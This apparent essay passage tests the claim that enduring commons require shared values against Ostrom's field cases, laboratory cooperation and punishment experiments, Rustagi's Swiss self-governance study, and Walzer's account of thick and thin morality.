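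In Ostrom's account, farmers were willing to keep the rules as long as most others did, and all this policing reassured them that most others would. She called this "quasi-voluntary compliance", a term from Margaret Levi's work on taxpayers. Taxpayers pay willingly when they expect others to pay, and they expect this partly because the state can punish those who don't. On this account, guards give farmers a reason to trust one another, and a village with plenty of trust might lose it within a few seasons of dismissing its guards. Step 1 may be right that a lasting commons needs trust, but that trust can result from the policing instead of being a value the villagers brought to it.

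### How high trust ranks

On page 211 Ostrom listed six conditions that make users more likely to adopt better rules, in rough order of importance:

1. Most users think they will be harmed if the rules stay as they are.
2. The change would affect most of them in similar ways.
3. Most of them care a lot about being able to go on using the resource.
4. Getting information, changing the rules and enforcing them are fairly cheap.
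5. Most users share norms of reciprocity and trust.
6. The group is small and stable.

Trust and reciprocity come fifth, below a shared fear of loss and a long-term interest in the resource. This counts against the objection, though not decisively. The list is about adopting new rules in a remote place under a government that takes no interest, and people may need more trust to maintain a rule than to adopt it. The fourth condition also depends partly on the fifth, since shared norms help make rules easier to enforce.

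Ostrom (2000), in *Reformulating the Commons*, again included trust and reciprocity among six attributes of users that favour self-government, this time without ranking them. Another of the six was a common understanding of how the resource works and how users' actions affect one another, which is agreement about facts. Acheson (2011), in *Ostrom for anthropologists*, accepted that small, homogeneous communities with much goodwill are likely to make effective rules, but pointed out that this does not explain how the norms arose. If neighbours came to trust one another because their canal worked, trust may have helped preserve the commons without being needed to start it.

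### Agreement within a community and between communities

Leibo and colleagues' claim is about how people with profound disagreements live together, so they need evidence from agreements between groups that have separate members, rules and interests. A village's agreement about its own pasture is different. The people of Törbel managed to share a pasture with each other, but that is little evidence of whether they could have shared one with a village of another faith.

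| Case | Who had to agree | Kind of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Törbel and the Japanese villages | Households in one village | Within |
| Mawelle | Fishers in one village | Within, but too little to limit the nets |
| Valencia and Castellón | Farmers on the same canals | Mostly within |
| Bodrum and Izmir | Groups of fishers with different boats | Between, and never reached |
| Philippine federation | Nine irrigation societies | Between, though many farmers belonged to more than one |
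| Los Angeles groundwater | Cities, companies and landowners | Between |
| Mojave groundwater | Water users across fifteen basins | Between, and never reached |

Valencia's history includes a deeper division than the table shows. Christian forces took the city from its Muslim rulers in 1238, and the new authorities tried to keep the water running as before. In 1244 a knight of King James I ordered several Muslim former irrigation officials to testify under oath about how they had divided the water. Some of the rules that farmers followed for centuries afterwards date from before the conquest. Rules made by people of one religion could evidently remain in use among people of another. But the Christians took over those rules as conquerors, and Spanish families received the land of Muslim families as they left, so the episode is not evidence that the two communities reached an agreement.

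The nine Philippine societies agreed to share a dam. Two built it together, a third joined under a written agreement in 1906, and others followed over the next half-century. Each kept its own finances and supplied workers and materials for the dam. Societies further downstream got less water in the dry season, yet when Siy asked farmers about their main irrigation problems, none complained that the water was shared unfairly. But Ostrom mentions no difference of religion or custom between the societies, so their cooperation is weak evidence about whether people who disagree deeply can cooperate.

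### Rivals over Los Angeles groundwater

The people who pumped groundwater from beneath Los Angeles had much less in common than the villagers of Törbel. They included cities, water companies, oil companies and landowners, about 500 in one basin and 750 in another. Many could invest elsewhere, so they gave less weight to the distant future than a family tied to its fields would. Ostrom attended the pumpers' meetings and interviewed them as a graduate student.

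A groundwater basin is a natural reservoir of sand and gravel. If pumpers take out more water than rain and streams replace, the gravel can compact and lose its capacity to hold water, and near the coast seawater flows in. California law encouraged pumpers to take water quickly. Landowners had rights to the water under their land, and cities and companies that supplied water elsewhere could take any surplus. But anyone who openly took non-surplus water for more than five years could acquire a right superior to the landowner's. Nobody knew how much water was surplus, so lawyers told their clients to pump what they needed and defend their right to it later, and everyone did.

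In the Raymond Basin, the city of Pasadena pumped as much water as the other 30 producers combined. It tried to negotiate voluntary cuts and failed, so in 1937 it went to court. In 1943 a referee reported that users were taking 29,400 acre-feet a year from a basin that could safely yield 21,900. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) The producers now all had the same figures, and knew that a judge would decide who lost water if they could not agree.

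On page 112, Ostrom simplifies the choice the pumpers faced. Suppose the landowners pump 12,000 acre-feet, the cities and companies pump 18,000, and the total has to fall to 22,000. If the judge favours the landowners, they keep 12,000 and the others get 10,000. If he favours the cities and companies, they keep 18,000 and the landowners get 4,000. Either side could therefore lose 8,000 acre-feet at trial. If they instead share the cut in proportion, each side keeps about 73 percent of what it pumped.

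A landowner who cared nothing about fairness could accept that bargain. The choice was closer for the cities and companies, which, with even odds, could expect 14,000 acre-feet from a trial, slightly more than the 13,200 that a proportional cut would leave them. They still had good reason to settle, because a trial would be long, expensive and risky, but a belief that equal sacrifice was fair may have helped persuade them.

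Thirty of the 32 parties signed the agreement within six months, and another signed later. The last, a land and water company, challenged the settlement up to the California Supreme Court and lost. The agreement treated all the users as having acquired rights against one another and reduced those rights proportionally, without deciding whose came first.

Agreement was harder to reach in the neighbouring West Basin, which had no dominant user like Pasadena and where seawater threatened coastal wells long before inland ones. Many users thought the salt was a local problem until a 1944 study found no natural barrier in the basin that would stop it. The users set up an association that paid for technical studies, opened its files to members and sent out a weekly newsletter. Three users went to court in 1945. When the referee recommended cutting pumping to 30,000 acre-feet a year, less than half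 of what users were taking, even supporters of a cut objected.

The association's engineers worked out that everyone could manage to pump 25 to 30 percent less, and its lawyers drafted an agreement based on that figure. Nobody who signed had to pump less until users with 80 percent of the rights had signed, so nobody risked cutting back alone. Enough users had signed by the end of 1954.

The inland city of Hawthorne refused to sign the agreement. Its officials believed the public should be supplied before industry, and thought the agreement favoured industrial users. They disagreed with the signers about what the water was for, as well as about how much each user should get. Hawthorne kept increasing its pumping, while those who had signed paid for more expensive imported water. In 1961 the court made a final settlement binding on everyone. A Hawthorne councilman congratulated the others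 on their victory and promised to fight it "through every court in the land." The city appealed, lost, and cut its pumping to the amount the court allowed. Ostrom does not report that its officials ever changed their view of who deserved the water.

The 1954 agreement still let West Basin's users take more water than the basin could safely yield, so they looked for ways to replenish it. By late 1955 they were considering a joint public agency with neighbouring Central Basin, but feared that Central Basin, which was larger, would dominate it. The chairman of their committee suggested drawing the agency's electoral districts so that each included land from both basins, and Central Basin's users promised not to dominate it. Voters approved the agency in 1959. Central Basin's users, who had watched West Basin's long case, settled their own water rights only after that. They negotiated most of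 the settlement before going to court in 1962 and finished in four years, for less than a sixth of what West Basin's case had cost.

Users in all three basins have rarely violated their agreements, which by 1990 had been in force for a combined 107 years. The court appointed a state agency as "watermaster" to measure what everyone pumped and publish the figures each year. When the Moneta Water Company took more than its share for a couple of years, the watermaster described its activities over several pages of an annual report, and the company soon began to comply.

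On page 213 Ostrom explained why she thought these users would probably have failed under a government that took no interest. They were numerous, with conflicting interests, poor information and high costs of changing the rules. They also gave relatively little weight to the future and were unwilling to rely on voluntary reciprocity. But they had a court that could turn a settlement into an order, government agencies that could measure the water, and a legislature that would pass a law letting them set up a new agency. The state also paid part of the cost. Ostrom later argued more generally that larger governments can help local users organise by providing information, places to settle disputes and support for enforcement.

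Step 1 is therefore too strong. A group can make and keep rules for a shared resource without much trust or reciprocity among its members if outside institutions do some of what trust would have done. Most users thought the settlements fair, and nearly all accepted the court's authority, which the objector can still count as shared values. But the record doesn't show whether they cared about fair process or just knew that the court could enforce its orders. The basins' institutions are also young compared with those of Törbel or Valencia. They were thirty or forty years old when Ostrom wrote, and she could only presume that they would last. And the users disagreed mainly about water and money, so their success is little evidence of how people divided by religion or by ideas of how to live would manage.

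### The same state, without the agreement

Water users in the Mojave Desert, northeast of Los Angeles, had the same state law and the same kind of courts, but they still failed. In 1966, a public agency created six years earlier went to court to settle water rights across the region. It treated the area as a single overused basin, although the area had fifteen groundwater basins, some connected and some not. In 1964 the agency had called overuse along the Mojave River an "unquestionable fact", but the state's water department had published a report denying that two of the large basins in the area were overused.

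Nobody set up an association where users could discuss the evidence. Large pumpers quarrelled with small ones, industry with agriculture, and supporters of growth with opponents. After several recall elections, the agency's case came to a halt in 1974. When Ostrom wrote in 1990, there was still no limit on pumping. The imported water the region was entitled to was going to other parts of southern California because nobody could agree on how to pay for distributing it.

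Ostrom concluded (p. 149) that people are unlikely to solve such problems if they see them differently, do not break them into manageable parts and do not recognise "the legitimacy of diverse interests." The first is a disagreement about facts, and the second is a mistake in method. The third is much closer to what the objector means by fair process, and its absence in the Mojave is some evidence that rivals need to recognise each other's interests even when the state provides courts and laws. But not every rival has to do so. West Basin could cope with Hawthorne because users holding 82 percent of the rights had signed the final agreement and a court could bind the rest, but the Mojave never had a comparable majority.

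## Whether people keep commons norms for their own sake

A farmer on one of Valencia's canals had guards, neighbours and grandchildren to think about, so his honesty could have had several causes. Experimenters can remove most of these causes. They pair anonymous strangers, have them play a game once for real money, and measure how much they give up. Because players can't build a reputation or earn a returned favour, their situation is reasonably close to that of a farmer alone at the sluice at night.

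Most of these games imitate the upkeep of a commons. Each player gets some money and decides how much of it to put into a shared fund. In an example from Ostrom (2000), *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, every 10 units put into the fund pay 5 units to each member, including the contributor. In a group of ten, that contribution creates 50 units but leaves the contributor 5 units poorer. Someone interested only in their own earnings therefore gives nothing, whatever the others do.

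Real players give 40 to 60 percent of their money on average in a one-round game, and about the same in the first round of a longer game. Contributions then fall, and more than 70 percent of players give nothing in a round they know is the last. Ostrom counted both results among the findings that experimenters had repeated so often that any theory had to explain them.

The decline could mean that players start out confused and gradually learn that giving doesn't pay. But when Isaac, Walker and Williams gave experienced players games of 10, 40 and 60 rounds, and told them the length beforehand, contributions fell more slowly in the longer games. If players were only learning that giving doesn't pay, they should have needed about the same number of rounds each time. The result doesn't prove that the players were generous, though, since a selfish player also has more reason to keep the others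 giving when many rounds remain.

The last round is a better test, and most players contribute nothing in it. Selfish players would do this, but so would reciprocators who had just spent several rounds with people who gave less and less, as many of these players had.

### Taking trust out of the game

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr published a way round this problem in 2001. Each player states in advance how much he would give for each amount the others might give, from nothing to the maximum. He doesn't have to guess what they will do, so his answers measure his willingness to cooperate separately from his trust in other people.

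*Historical Self-Governance and Norms of Cooperation* (Rustagi, 2024) used this method with 262 people from 174 Swiss municipalities. Two strangers each received 100 francs and could put any multiple of 10 into a shared fund. Rustagi increased the fund by half and divided it equally, so every 10 francs contributed cost the giver 2.50 and brought the other player 7.50. Each player knew only that the other was from Switzerland.

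Hardly anyone gave everything regardless of what the partner did. The people who cooperated mostly did so conditionally, giving more when the partner gave more. The share of people who do this varies considerably by place. Rustagi cites earlier studies that put it at 69 percent in Denmark and 34 percent in Ethiopia. The pattern extends beyond rich countries and students. Ward, Alvi and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation and the management of local common resources in remote rural communities*, ran a variant of the game in the Indian state of Odisha and found that a significant portion of the villagers were conditional cooperators. Their expectations of what their neighbours would contribute were also somewhat open to change.

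Conditional cooperators in these games give up money for strangers who will never know who gave it. This meets the working definition of a value, and it is hard to explain as fear of blame. But the value is reciprocity, since they give nothing to partners who give nothing. Someone like the principled farmer, who would keep to his turns even if his neighbour cheated, should appear in these experiments as an unconditional giver, and the Swiss sample contained almost none.

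In a second Swiss game, the same people played with partners from their own language group or from another one. They were just as ready to return cooperation to the other group as to their own. The difference between these groups is mild, since they are citizens of a country that has long had several languages, but the result suggests that people can extend reciprocity beyond those who share their culture.

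Other experimenters have asked people directly which outcomes they prefer. Ahn, Ostrom and Walker had 136 people play a one-off prisoner's dilemma and then rank the possible outcomes before learning what their partner had done. Forty percent preferred mutual cooperation to cheating a cooperative partner, although cheating would have paid them substantially more, and another 27 percent were indifferent. About a third ranked the outcomes as a purely selfish person would. People gave up no money by stating these preferences, and some may have wanted to look decent.

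People gave much less cooperative rankings after a bad experience. In a later experiment, 72 people played twelve rounds with changing partners, and many of them repeatedly met partners who refused to cooperate. Afterward, only 19 percent ranked mutual cooperation above successful cheating, and 17 percent were indifferent between the two. Ostrom concluded that experience had weakened the norms without eliminating them. An institution that spares people such experiences may therefore protect their values as well as depend on them.

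### Egoists, cooperators and punishers

Ostrom concluded from this that a population contains several types of people. Rational egoists care only about their own material gain. Conditional cooperators start to cooperate when they expect others to reciprocate, and continue as long as enough of them do. Willing punishers scold or fine people who don't do their share, even when doing so leaves them worse off. A person can be both a conditional cooperator and a willing punisher.

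Conditional cooperators differ in how much free riding they will tolerate. The least tolerant cut their contributions first, which leads slightly more tolerant members to cut theirs, and so on until only the most determined are still contributing. A group can therefore end up with widespread free riding even though most of its members would have preferred to cooperate.

Discussion can stop cooperation from declining over repeated rounds. When players can discuss the game face to face, they cooperate much more, even in the last round. They use the time to work out the best joint plan, extract promises and tell people off when contributions fall short. Nothing enforces the promises, so a selfish player should make one and break it. Promises sent through a computer terminal work much less well. That is consistent with people feeling bound by promises they make in person, but players who meet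 also lose their anonymity and may not want to run into someone they have cheated.

Penalties can also lead people who have little trust in others to cooperate. In experiments in the United States, Switzerland and Japan, the people who trusted others least at the start were more willing than the rest to pay for a system of penalties, and once they had one, they were likely to become strong cooperators. The Castellón farmers who paid for guards may also have had little trust in one another and wanted enforcement so that they could cooperate.

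Punishing is itself a sacrifice, so one can also ask whether punishers act on principle. In *Conditional punishment*, Li, Molleman and van Dolder (2020) tested 999 people in a one-off game. If both players cooperated, each earned 18 points. If one cheated the other, the cheat earned 25 and the victim 9. A player could then spend up to 10 points on punishing a cheat, who lost 3 points for every point spent. The game ended there, so punishing could not benefit the punisher later.

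Players stated in advance how severely they would punish if an earlier group of players had behaved in various ways. The earlier group had no effect on anyone's earnings. One set of players considered different levels of cooperation in the earlier group, and 64 percent chose to punish in at least one case. The other set considered different levels of punishment, and 55 percent did. Some players punished equally severely whatever the earlier group had done. Among those of them who had cooperated, the most common choice was to spend 8 points, which would leave them and the cheat with 1 point each. They apparently cared enough about not being worse off than a cheat to give up nearly everything they had earned.

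Many others decided how much to punish based on what the earlier group had done. Players whom Li and colleagues call norm enforcers would spend an average of 1.6 points on punishment if almost nobody in that group had cooperated, and 6.3 points if almost everybody had. Conformist punishers raised their spending from 0.8 to 6.5 points as punishment in the earlier group rose from nothing to the maximum. So a good deal of moral indignation at free riders, like cooperation, depends on what other people do.

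Li and colleagues then built a simple model to see what such a mixture of people would do over time. The people in the model cooperate only if they think that more than half of the others would punish a cheat. Norm enforcers punish if they think more than half cooperate, and conformists punish if they think more than half punish. When mistakes are rare and everyone can observe everyone else, cooperation wins in the long run if

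independent punishers + ½ (norm enforcers + conformists) > ½

where each term is a share of the population. If 30 percent of a village punish cheats no matter what and 45 percent do so conditionally, the total is 52.5 percent and cooperation prevails, although the remaining quarter never punish anyone. Nobody in this village has to value cooperation for its own sake, because they all cooperate to avoid punishment. The model does need a fair number of people who dislike cheating enough to pay for punishing it. It also assumes that nobody changes type, so it cannot tell us where such people come from.

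Ostrom used a different kind of model, from work by Güth and Kliemt, to explain why the types coexist. In this model, people who earn more tend to spread their attitudes to others. If everyone can see who is trustworthy, trustworthy people find willing partners and egoists die out, but if nobody can tell, egoists exploit the trustworthy and take over. When people have information that is better than guesswork but unreliable, as they usually do in a village, trustworthy people survive as a substantial share of the population. On this theory, we should therefore not expect everyone in a village to share the same commitment to reciprocity.

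Punishment can also go wrong. Li and colleagues' players could punish only cheats, but in the cross-cultural experiments that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter published in 2008, some free riders punished people who had cooperated. Letting everyone punish helps only if most of them agree on who should be punished. This supports step 1 of the objection, that enduring commons need shared norms, although people need to agree on what counts as an offence more than they all need to feel strongly about it.

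### Conditional cooperators in real forests

Playing a half-hour game is very different from managing a forest that people live in. The closest link between the two comes from the Bale Mountains of Ethiopia, where a state programme with German support gave groups of Arsi Oromo herders and farmers formal rights over blocks of forest from 2000 onwards. Cattle had been eating so many young trees that the forest was hardly renewing itself. In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (2010), Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld had members of 49 of these groups play the conditional contribution game and compared the results with the state of their forests. They found that conditional cooperation and the time people spent on patrol both helped explain which groups did well.

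In a later working paper, *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital in Commons Management*, Rustagi added the groups' written rules to the analysis. He found that 46 percent of the groups banned grazing for two to five months a year, while the others allowed it all year. The forests averaged 67 young trees per hectare, ranging from 13 to more than 165. The groups that did best had both a grazing ban and members who were strongly inclined to cooperate conditionally. A one-standard-deviation increase in the combination of the two was associated with 24 more young trees per hectare, and the pattern held in a second count seven years later.

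Conditional cooperation made no measurable difference to the number of young trees without a ban, and a ban didn't help without conditional cooperators. In some of the calculations, a ban without them was associated with fewer trees. Rustagi suggests that an unenforced rule may cause frustration, or that free riders may have punished the people who tried to enforce it.

The groups were not created at random, so villages with good rules and cooperative people might have had better forests for some other reason. Rustagi checked this by comparing broadleaf trees, which cattle eat when young, with conifers, which cattle avoid. The combination of rules and cooperators had a large effect on the broadleaf trees and almost none on the conifers. The effect was largest for *Hagenia abyssinica*, whose leaves cattle particularly like. Better soil or richer villagers would be unlikely to produce that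 pattern.

Conditional cooperators in groups with grazing bans spent twice as much time monitoring the forest as those in groups without bans. They were also almost certain that their group would punish anyone who cut down trees, and they expected more from their partners in the game. The people who cared about fair dealing did the enforcing, and the rules defined what they enforced.

This is stronger evidence for the objection than anything in the medieval records, because Rustagi measured cooperation in an anonymous game and compared it with the programme agency's counts of young trees. It shows that a real commons can depend on members who would return cooperation even when nobody is watching. But not every member has to be like that. The Ethiopian figure of 34 percent suggests that such people were a minority among the forest users. The groups also had some outside help, since the programme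 charged a higher rent to groups with fewer young trees. This gave even selfish members a reason to want the forest to recover, though not to patrol it themselves.

### Rules that people vote for

None of this shows how people became cooperators. A village may have made fair rules because its people already cared about fairness, or they may have come to care about fairness after living under the rules. In Bardhan's survey of 48 irrigation systems in southern India, which Ostrom cites, farmers who said that most farmers had helped write the rules thought better of the rules and of how well others obeyed them. Canals were in worse repair where farmers thought a local elite had made the rules. Writing the rules together may have produced these differences, but farmers who already trusted each other would also have found it easier to write rules together.

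In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) separated the two in a laboratory. They put 276 Brown University students into groups of four, whose members played a prisoner's dilemma with one another for ten rounds. Two cooperators earned 50 points each and two defectors 40 each, while someone who defected against a cooperator earned 60 and left the other with 10. Cooperation fell from 32 percent in the first round to 7 percent in the tenth.

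Each group then voted on a fine that would cut the lone defector's 60 points to 48. In some groups, chosen at random, the computer ignored the votes, decided whether to introduce the fine, and told the players it had done so. This allowed a comparison of students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether their group or the computer had chosen it.

| First round under the fine | Group chose it | Computer imposed it |
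|---|---|---|
| Students who had voted for the fine | 82% cooperated | 58% cooperated |
| Students who had voted against it | 41% cooperated | 42% cooperated |

Choosing the fine together raised cooperation among its supporters by 24 percentage points, and the difference lasted through most of the ten remaining rounds. The choice had no effect on opponents at first. They cooperated more for a few rounds in the middle, partly because they kept meeting cooperative partners, but the effect then faded.

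Players also learn from a successful vote that others in the group want to cooperate, and this knowledge might have caused the difference in cooperation. To check, Dal Bó and colleagues ran sessions with another 148 students, in which the computer usually imposed the fine but some players learned that at least two members of their group had voted for it. Supporters of the fine who learned this cooperated 62.5 percent of the time, so the information could account for only about a fifth of the difference.

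Some of the students seem to have wanted something other than points, and voting may have made them care about the rule. With the fine in place, a player earns more points by cooperating than by defecting only if the partner is more than about 94 percent likely to cooperate. In the groups that had chosen the fine, 72 percent of players cooperated in the first round, so a cooperator could expect roughly 39 points and a defector 46. Either the cooperators were far too optimistic about their partners or they were willing to lose a few points to do their part. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that the vote may have strengthened a cooperative norm or may simply have helped the players coordinate.

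A later study, *The Democracy Effect*, favours the coordination explanation. It reanalysed the same data by a different method and confirmed that voting had made a difference. But it found no such effect in another experiment, in which people did a task that took real effort and their earnings did not depend on how hard anyone else worked. If a vote attached people to a rule for its own sake, it should have affected them there too. One negative result from a different task doesn't settle the matter, but it suggests that voting works mainly by changing what people expect of one another. In the two-farmer canal, voting would raise p, the reciprocator's confidence in his neighbour, and leave his guilt unchanged.

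### Rules that come from outside

Outside rules can leave people less cooperative. Frohlich and Oppenheimer had some groups play an ordinary prisoner's dilemma throughout, while others began under an imposed scheme that made cooperation profitable. The scheme worked while it was in place, but once the experimenters removed it and everyone played the ordinary game, the groups that had never had it cooperated more, especially if they had been able to talk face to face. Ostrom reports a similar result from three Colombian villages, where Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis had villagers play a game about harvesting a common-pool resource. An outside rule with patchy enforcement produced less cooperation than letting the villagers talk.

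Ostrom's explanation was that people left to themselves have the chance to develop norms, which they never need to do under strict external policing. Weak external policing may be worse than either, because it discourages norms and also tempts people to break the rules at little risk of getting caught. This suggests that shared values in a commons come partly from self-government, since the same people cooperate less when someone else governs them.

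However, *The interactive effect of endogenous and exogenous institutions on forest use practices* found that, among 446 households in three culturally different parts of Cameroon, state forest institutions restrained what people took from the forest, both alone and in combination with community institutions. The Los Angeles pumpers also kept their agreements well under a court and a state watermaster. The effect of an outside authority seems to depend on how well it enforces its rules and whether it leaves users room to run their own affairs. The Cameroonian result shows restraint but not what people value, because households may take less wood out of fear of the forest service.

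### Six centuries of practice

Laboratory sessions are too short to show anyone acquiring a value. Rustagi's Swiss study is much more useful for that because it uses a historical accident that gave some places self-government nearly six hundred years before others.

In the early thirteenth century, four noble dynasties ruled most of what is now Switzerland. One of them, the House of Zaehringen, died out in 1218, when its last duke died in an accident a few years after his only child. The lands he had held from the Holy Roman Emperor went back to the emperor, who freed them from noble rule, and citizens there began to take part in government. Other areas remained largely feudal until Napoleon's reforms of 1803. Self-government was far from equal by modern standards, but its councils gave different interest groups equal numbers of seats and made members attend and argue face to face. No group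 could dictate to the rest, so each had to trade concessions with the others.

Rustagi scored each of the 262 players in the contribution game by how consistently they gave more when their partner gave more. A score of 1 meant a perfect match and 0 meant no relation. People from places with a long history of self-government averaged 0.83, while people from the other places averaged 0.43. For every extra 10 francs their partner put in, the first group added more than 7 francs and the second added 3.60.

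This comparison has the same weakness as the Indian survey. Some remote alpine communities had chosen self-government themselves, perhaps because their people were already good at cooperating. Rustagi therefore also compared places by whether they had belonged to the Zaehringen lands that returned to the emperor, a change nobody there had chosen. People from those lands scored 0.79 and everyone else scored 0.59. This gap is smaller than in the first comparison because many of the other places had become self-governing in another way. After adjusting for that, Rustagi estimates the effect of self-government at about 0.5, close to the result of the first comparison.

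The dynasty had also owned private lands, which passed to the husbands of the duke's two sisters and stayed feudal. People from the formerly imperial lands were more cooperative than people from these private lands. Because the same family had ruled both, its rule is unlikely to explain the difference.

All Swiss municipalities have now governed themselves for two centuries, so something must have preserved the difference between those with longer and shorter histories of self-government. Swiss people who had moved away from their birthplace still differed according to its history, even when they lived in the same canton, which suggests that they had learned the norm at home as children. Municipalities with the longer history also hold twice as many local referendums and initiatives today, and Rustagi thinks the norm and the institution have been reinforcing each other.

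Only 71 of the study's players came from the former imperial lands, and the argument depends on those lands having been similar to the others in 1218, which Rustagi can check only through rough indicators such as altitude, navigable rivers and early churches. The institution was also municipal government as a whole, and managing a commons was only part of its work (in one rural area, for example, a referendum made a powerful monastery pay the same grazing tax per cow as everybody else). But the game measured what people gave up for an anonymous stranger, which the records of Törbel and Valencia could not show. The study is the best evidence available that people can learn to value reciprocity by taking part in a fair procedure over generations.

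The share of conditional cooperators, who give more when others do, was 34 percentage points higher in the places with a long history of self-government, while the few people who always gave everything were slightly rarer there. People in these places seem to have learned from centuries of bargaining to insist on a fair exchange rather than to give unconditionally.

### Which came first

If norms of reciprocity can grow out of self-government, a commons can begin before most villagers hold them. It could start with households that fear losing their pasture, provided some are ready to cooperate if others do and some are willing to report cheats. Five centuries later, a researcher may find that most of the village values the pasture rule for its own sake, but that would not show that the founders did.

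This weakens step 1 if "need" means that the values have to come first. Some people still have to be willing to cooperate when others do and to spend time enforcing cooperation, because grazing bans didn't help the Ethiopian groups that had few conditional cooperators. A commons can apparently begin with a minority of such people, and Ostrom's mixture of types suggests that the rest never have to become like them.

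The objection holds up much better as a description of the old commons. A village that has taught its children to value reciprocity for centuries does have shared values, however it acquired them. Its commons may also have come to depend on that value. Ostrom notes that some self-organised commons in areas of rapid settlement collapsed fairly quickly after newcomers arrived who did not trust the others and were slow to learn their norms. Those commons still had their rules when the newcomers arrived.

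The founders are therefore better evidence for Leibo and colleagues' view than their descendants are, because they had to agree on rules before the rules had time to shape anyone's character. But the founders of Törbel's association left only their articles of 1483, with no account of what they thought of one another. Ostrom herself watched the Los Angeles pumpers agree on their rules, but they had a judge's help.

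## Whether agreement on rules can be separated from agreement on values

If a community can agree on its rules without agreeing on its values, written rules like Törbel's articles are poor evidence for step 3 of the objection, which infers shared values from shared norms.

A rule might be separable from values in any of three senses:

- Content: the rule states no ideal. "Open your gate only on your own day" doesn't mention fairness.
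- Motive: people keep the rule for different reasons, some of which may have nothing to do with right and wrong.
- Justification: people with different outlooks can each defend the rule, on grounds that the others reject.

A rule can be separable from values in its wording but not in people's reasons for following it, or the other way round. Monks who keep silent at meals may all do so for the love of God, though their rule mentions only talking. A commandment to honour God states an ideal, yet a man may keep it to please his wife. Agreement is thin when people accept the same rule or general principle but differ over the reasons for it or its wider meaning. It is thick when they also share the reasons, the ideals and the way of life behind it.

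### Rules that state no ideal

Crawford and Ostrom did not include purpose in their list of the parts of a rule, so a rule about sluice gates can be complete without mentioning fairness. Even farmers who agree on little else can use a calendar to check whether someone opened a gate on the wrong day.

Other rules contain words that nobody can apply without making a judgement. Ostrom reports that in Valencia, a farmer whose turn has come may take all the water he needs, for as long as he likes, provided he doesn't waste it. His neighbours therefore have to agree roughly on what waste is. In Murcia, further south, each farmer has the water for a fixed period instead, so nobody has to judge how he uses it. But a fixed timetable is awkward to adapt when farmers sell or divide their land, so a community that keeps judgement out of its rules gives up some flexibility.

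A rule can also favour one idea of fairness without stating any. Suppose three farms share 60 hours of canal water. The large farm has 6 hectares, the middling farm has 3 and the small farm has 1. Last year the large farm's owner did 10 days' work on the canal, and the other two owners did 20 days each. The table gives each farm's hours under different rules, with a commons that used a similar rule.

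| Rule | Large farm | Middling farm | Small farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to land (Valencia) | 36 | 18 | 6 |
| In proportion to work (Philippine zanjeras) | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| Equal shares for each household (fodder in Japanese villages) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Tradable rights (Alicante) | Depends on trade | Depends on trade | Depends on trade |

The small farm gets four times as much water when water is divided by work as when it is divided by land. Each rule can be stated without mentioning an ideal, and each can reasonably be defended as the fair one. Even if all three owners sincerely cared about fairness, that alone wouldn't determine which rule they should choose.

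### Whether the commons shared an idea of fairness

In Valencia the right to water belongs to the land, so a farmer who buys an irrigated field also gets its water. In ordinary dry seasons the water passes down the canal from farm to farm in a fixed order, and anyone who isn't ready when it arrives waits for the next round.

In Alicante, on the coast to the south, people began trading water rights separately from land shortly after the Christian conquest. Before each round of irrigation, rights-holders collected slips of paper, each worth between a third of a minute and an hour of water. Farmers who needed more could buy slips at an informal market on Sunday mornings or at the auction that followed. The price rose in dry periods, so a farmer's supply depended partly on what he could pay.

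The Philippine irrigation societies linked benefits to work. A member's share gave him one vote and a portion of the land, and obliged him to supply labour and materials. Nine of the societies maintained a dam together. The three that contributed 48 percent of the labour and materials received 55 percent of the water, the three that contributed 30 percent received 25 percent, and the three that contributed 22 percent received 20 percent. Robert Siy calculated that sending more water downstream would have raised harvests there without lowering them upstream. But he pointed out that a society with more water might have had to supply more labour than it could manage.

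One Japanese village had each household send one adult to the common land to cut grass for winter fodder. When the temple bell rang, they lined up and cut in step so that nobody strayed into a neighbour's sickle. Once the grass had dried, they tied it into equal bundles, made one pile for each household and drew lots for the piles. A household of eight got no more than a household of three, so the rule treated households equally but left people in larger ones with less each.

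One can describe all four arrangements as giving people their due. Aristotle remarked that everyone agrees a just distribution follows merit, but that democrats, oligarchs and aristocrats each mean something different by merit. If fairness is only the principle that people with equal claims should get equal shares, all these communities shared it, but none could use it to decide whether a claim should come from land, work, money or membership.

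Different rules don't prove that people had different values. Ostrom attributed the variety in rules partly to physical conditions, and partly to culture and to economic and political relationships. Villagers can sort dried grass into equal piles before anyone claims one, for example, but they can't divide a river that way. Physical conditions probably don't explain all of the variety, though. Some Swiss villages allotted summer grazing according to how many animals a farmer could feed through the winter, and others according to how much meadow he owned, how much hay he made, what his land was worth or how many shares he held in a cooperative. A few let every citizen send the same number of animals.

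Valencia's farmers also changed rules with the weather. When water was abundant, they took as much as they needed whenever there was some in the canal. In ordinary dry seasons they took turns, and in an extraordinary drought the crops in greatest need came first. Their idea of fairness probably didn't change every time the river fell. They may have held several ideas of fairness at once, or have cared mostly that everybody followed the same rule. Either way, an observer who knew only the rule in force could not have worked out the value behind it.

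The political philosopher Michael Walzer described what such communities might have in common. In *Thick and Thin* (1994), he recalled television pictures of people marching in Prague in 1989 with signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". He knew at once what they meant, though he had never lived as they had. They wanted an end to arbitrary arrests, official lies and the privileges of the party elite. They would have disagreed with one another, and with him, about taxes or health care. Similarly, readers agree immediately with the prophet Isaiah when he condemns "grinding the face of the poor", even if they would find much of his wider idea of justice strange.

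On this account, the communities shared some of the same ideas about what is unfair. A farmer from Alicante would understand a Japanese villager's anger at somebody who had switched the piles after lots were drawn for them, and a Valencian's complaint about a guard who let his cousin irrigate early. But he could agree with both complaints and still think that people should be able to sell their water.

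Walzer wrote that morality is "thick from the beginning" and that the thin part consists of features that recur in many thick moralities and become visible on special occasions, such as a march against tyranny. Thin morality does not exist apart from these thick moralities, and he warned against treating it as a foundation on which each culture builds. Anyone who tries to write it down will use the language of their own culture. Modern Americans and Europeans, for example, will probably write about rights.

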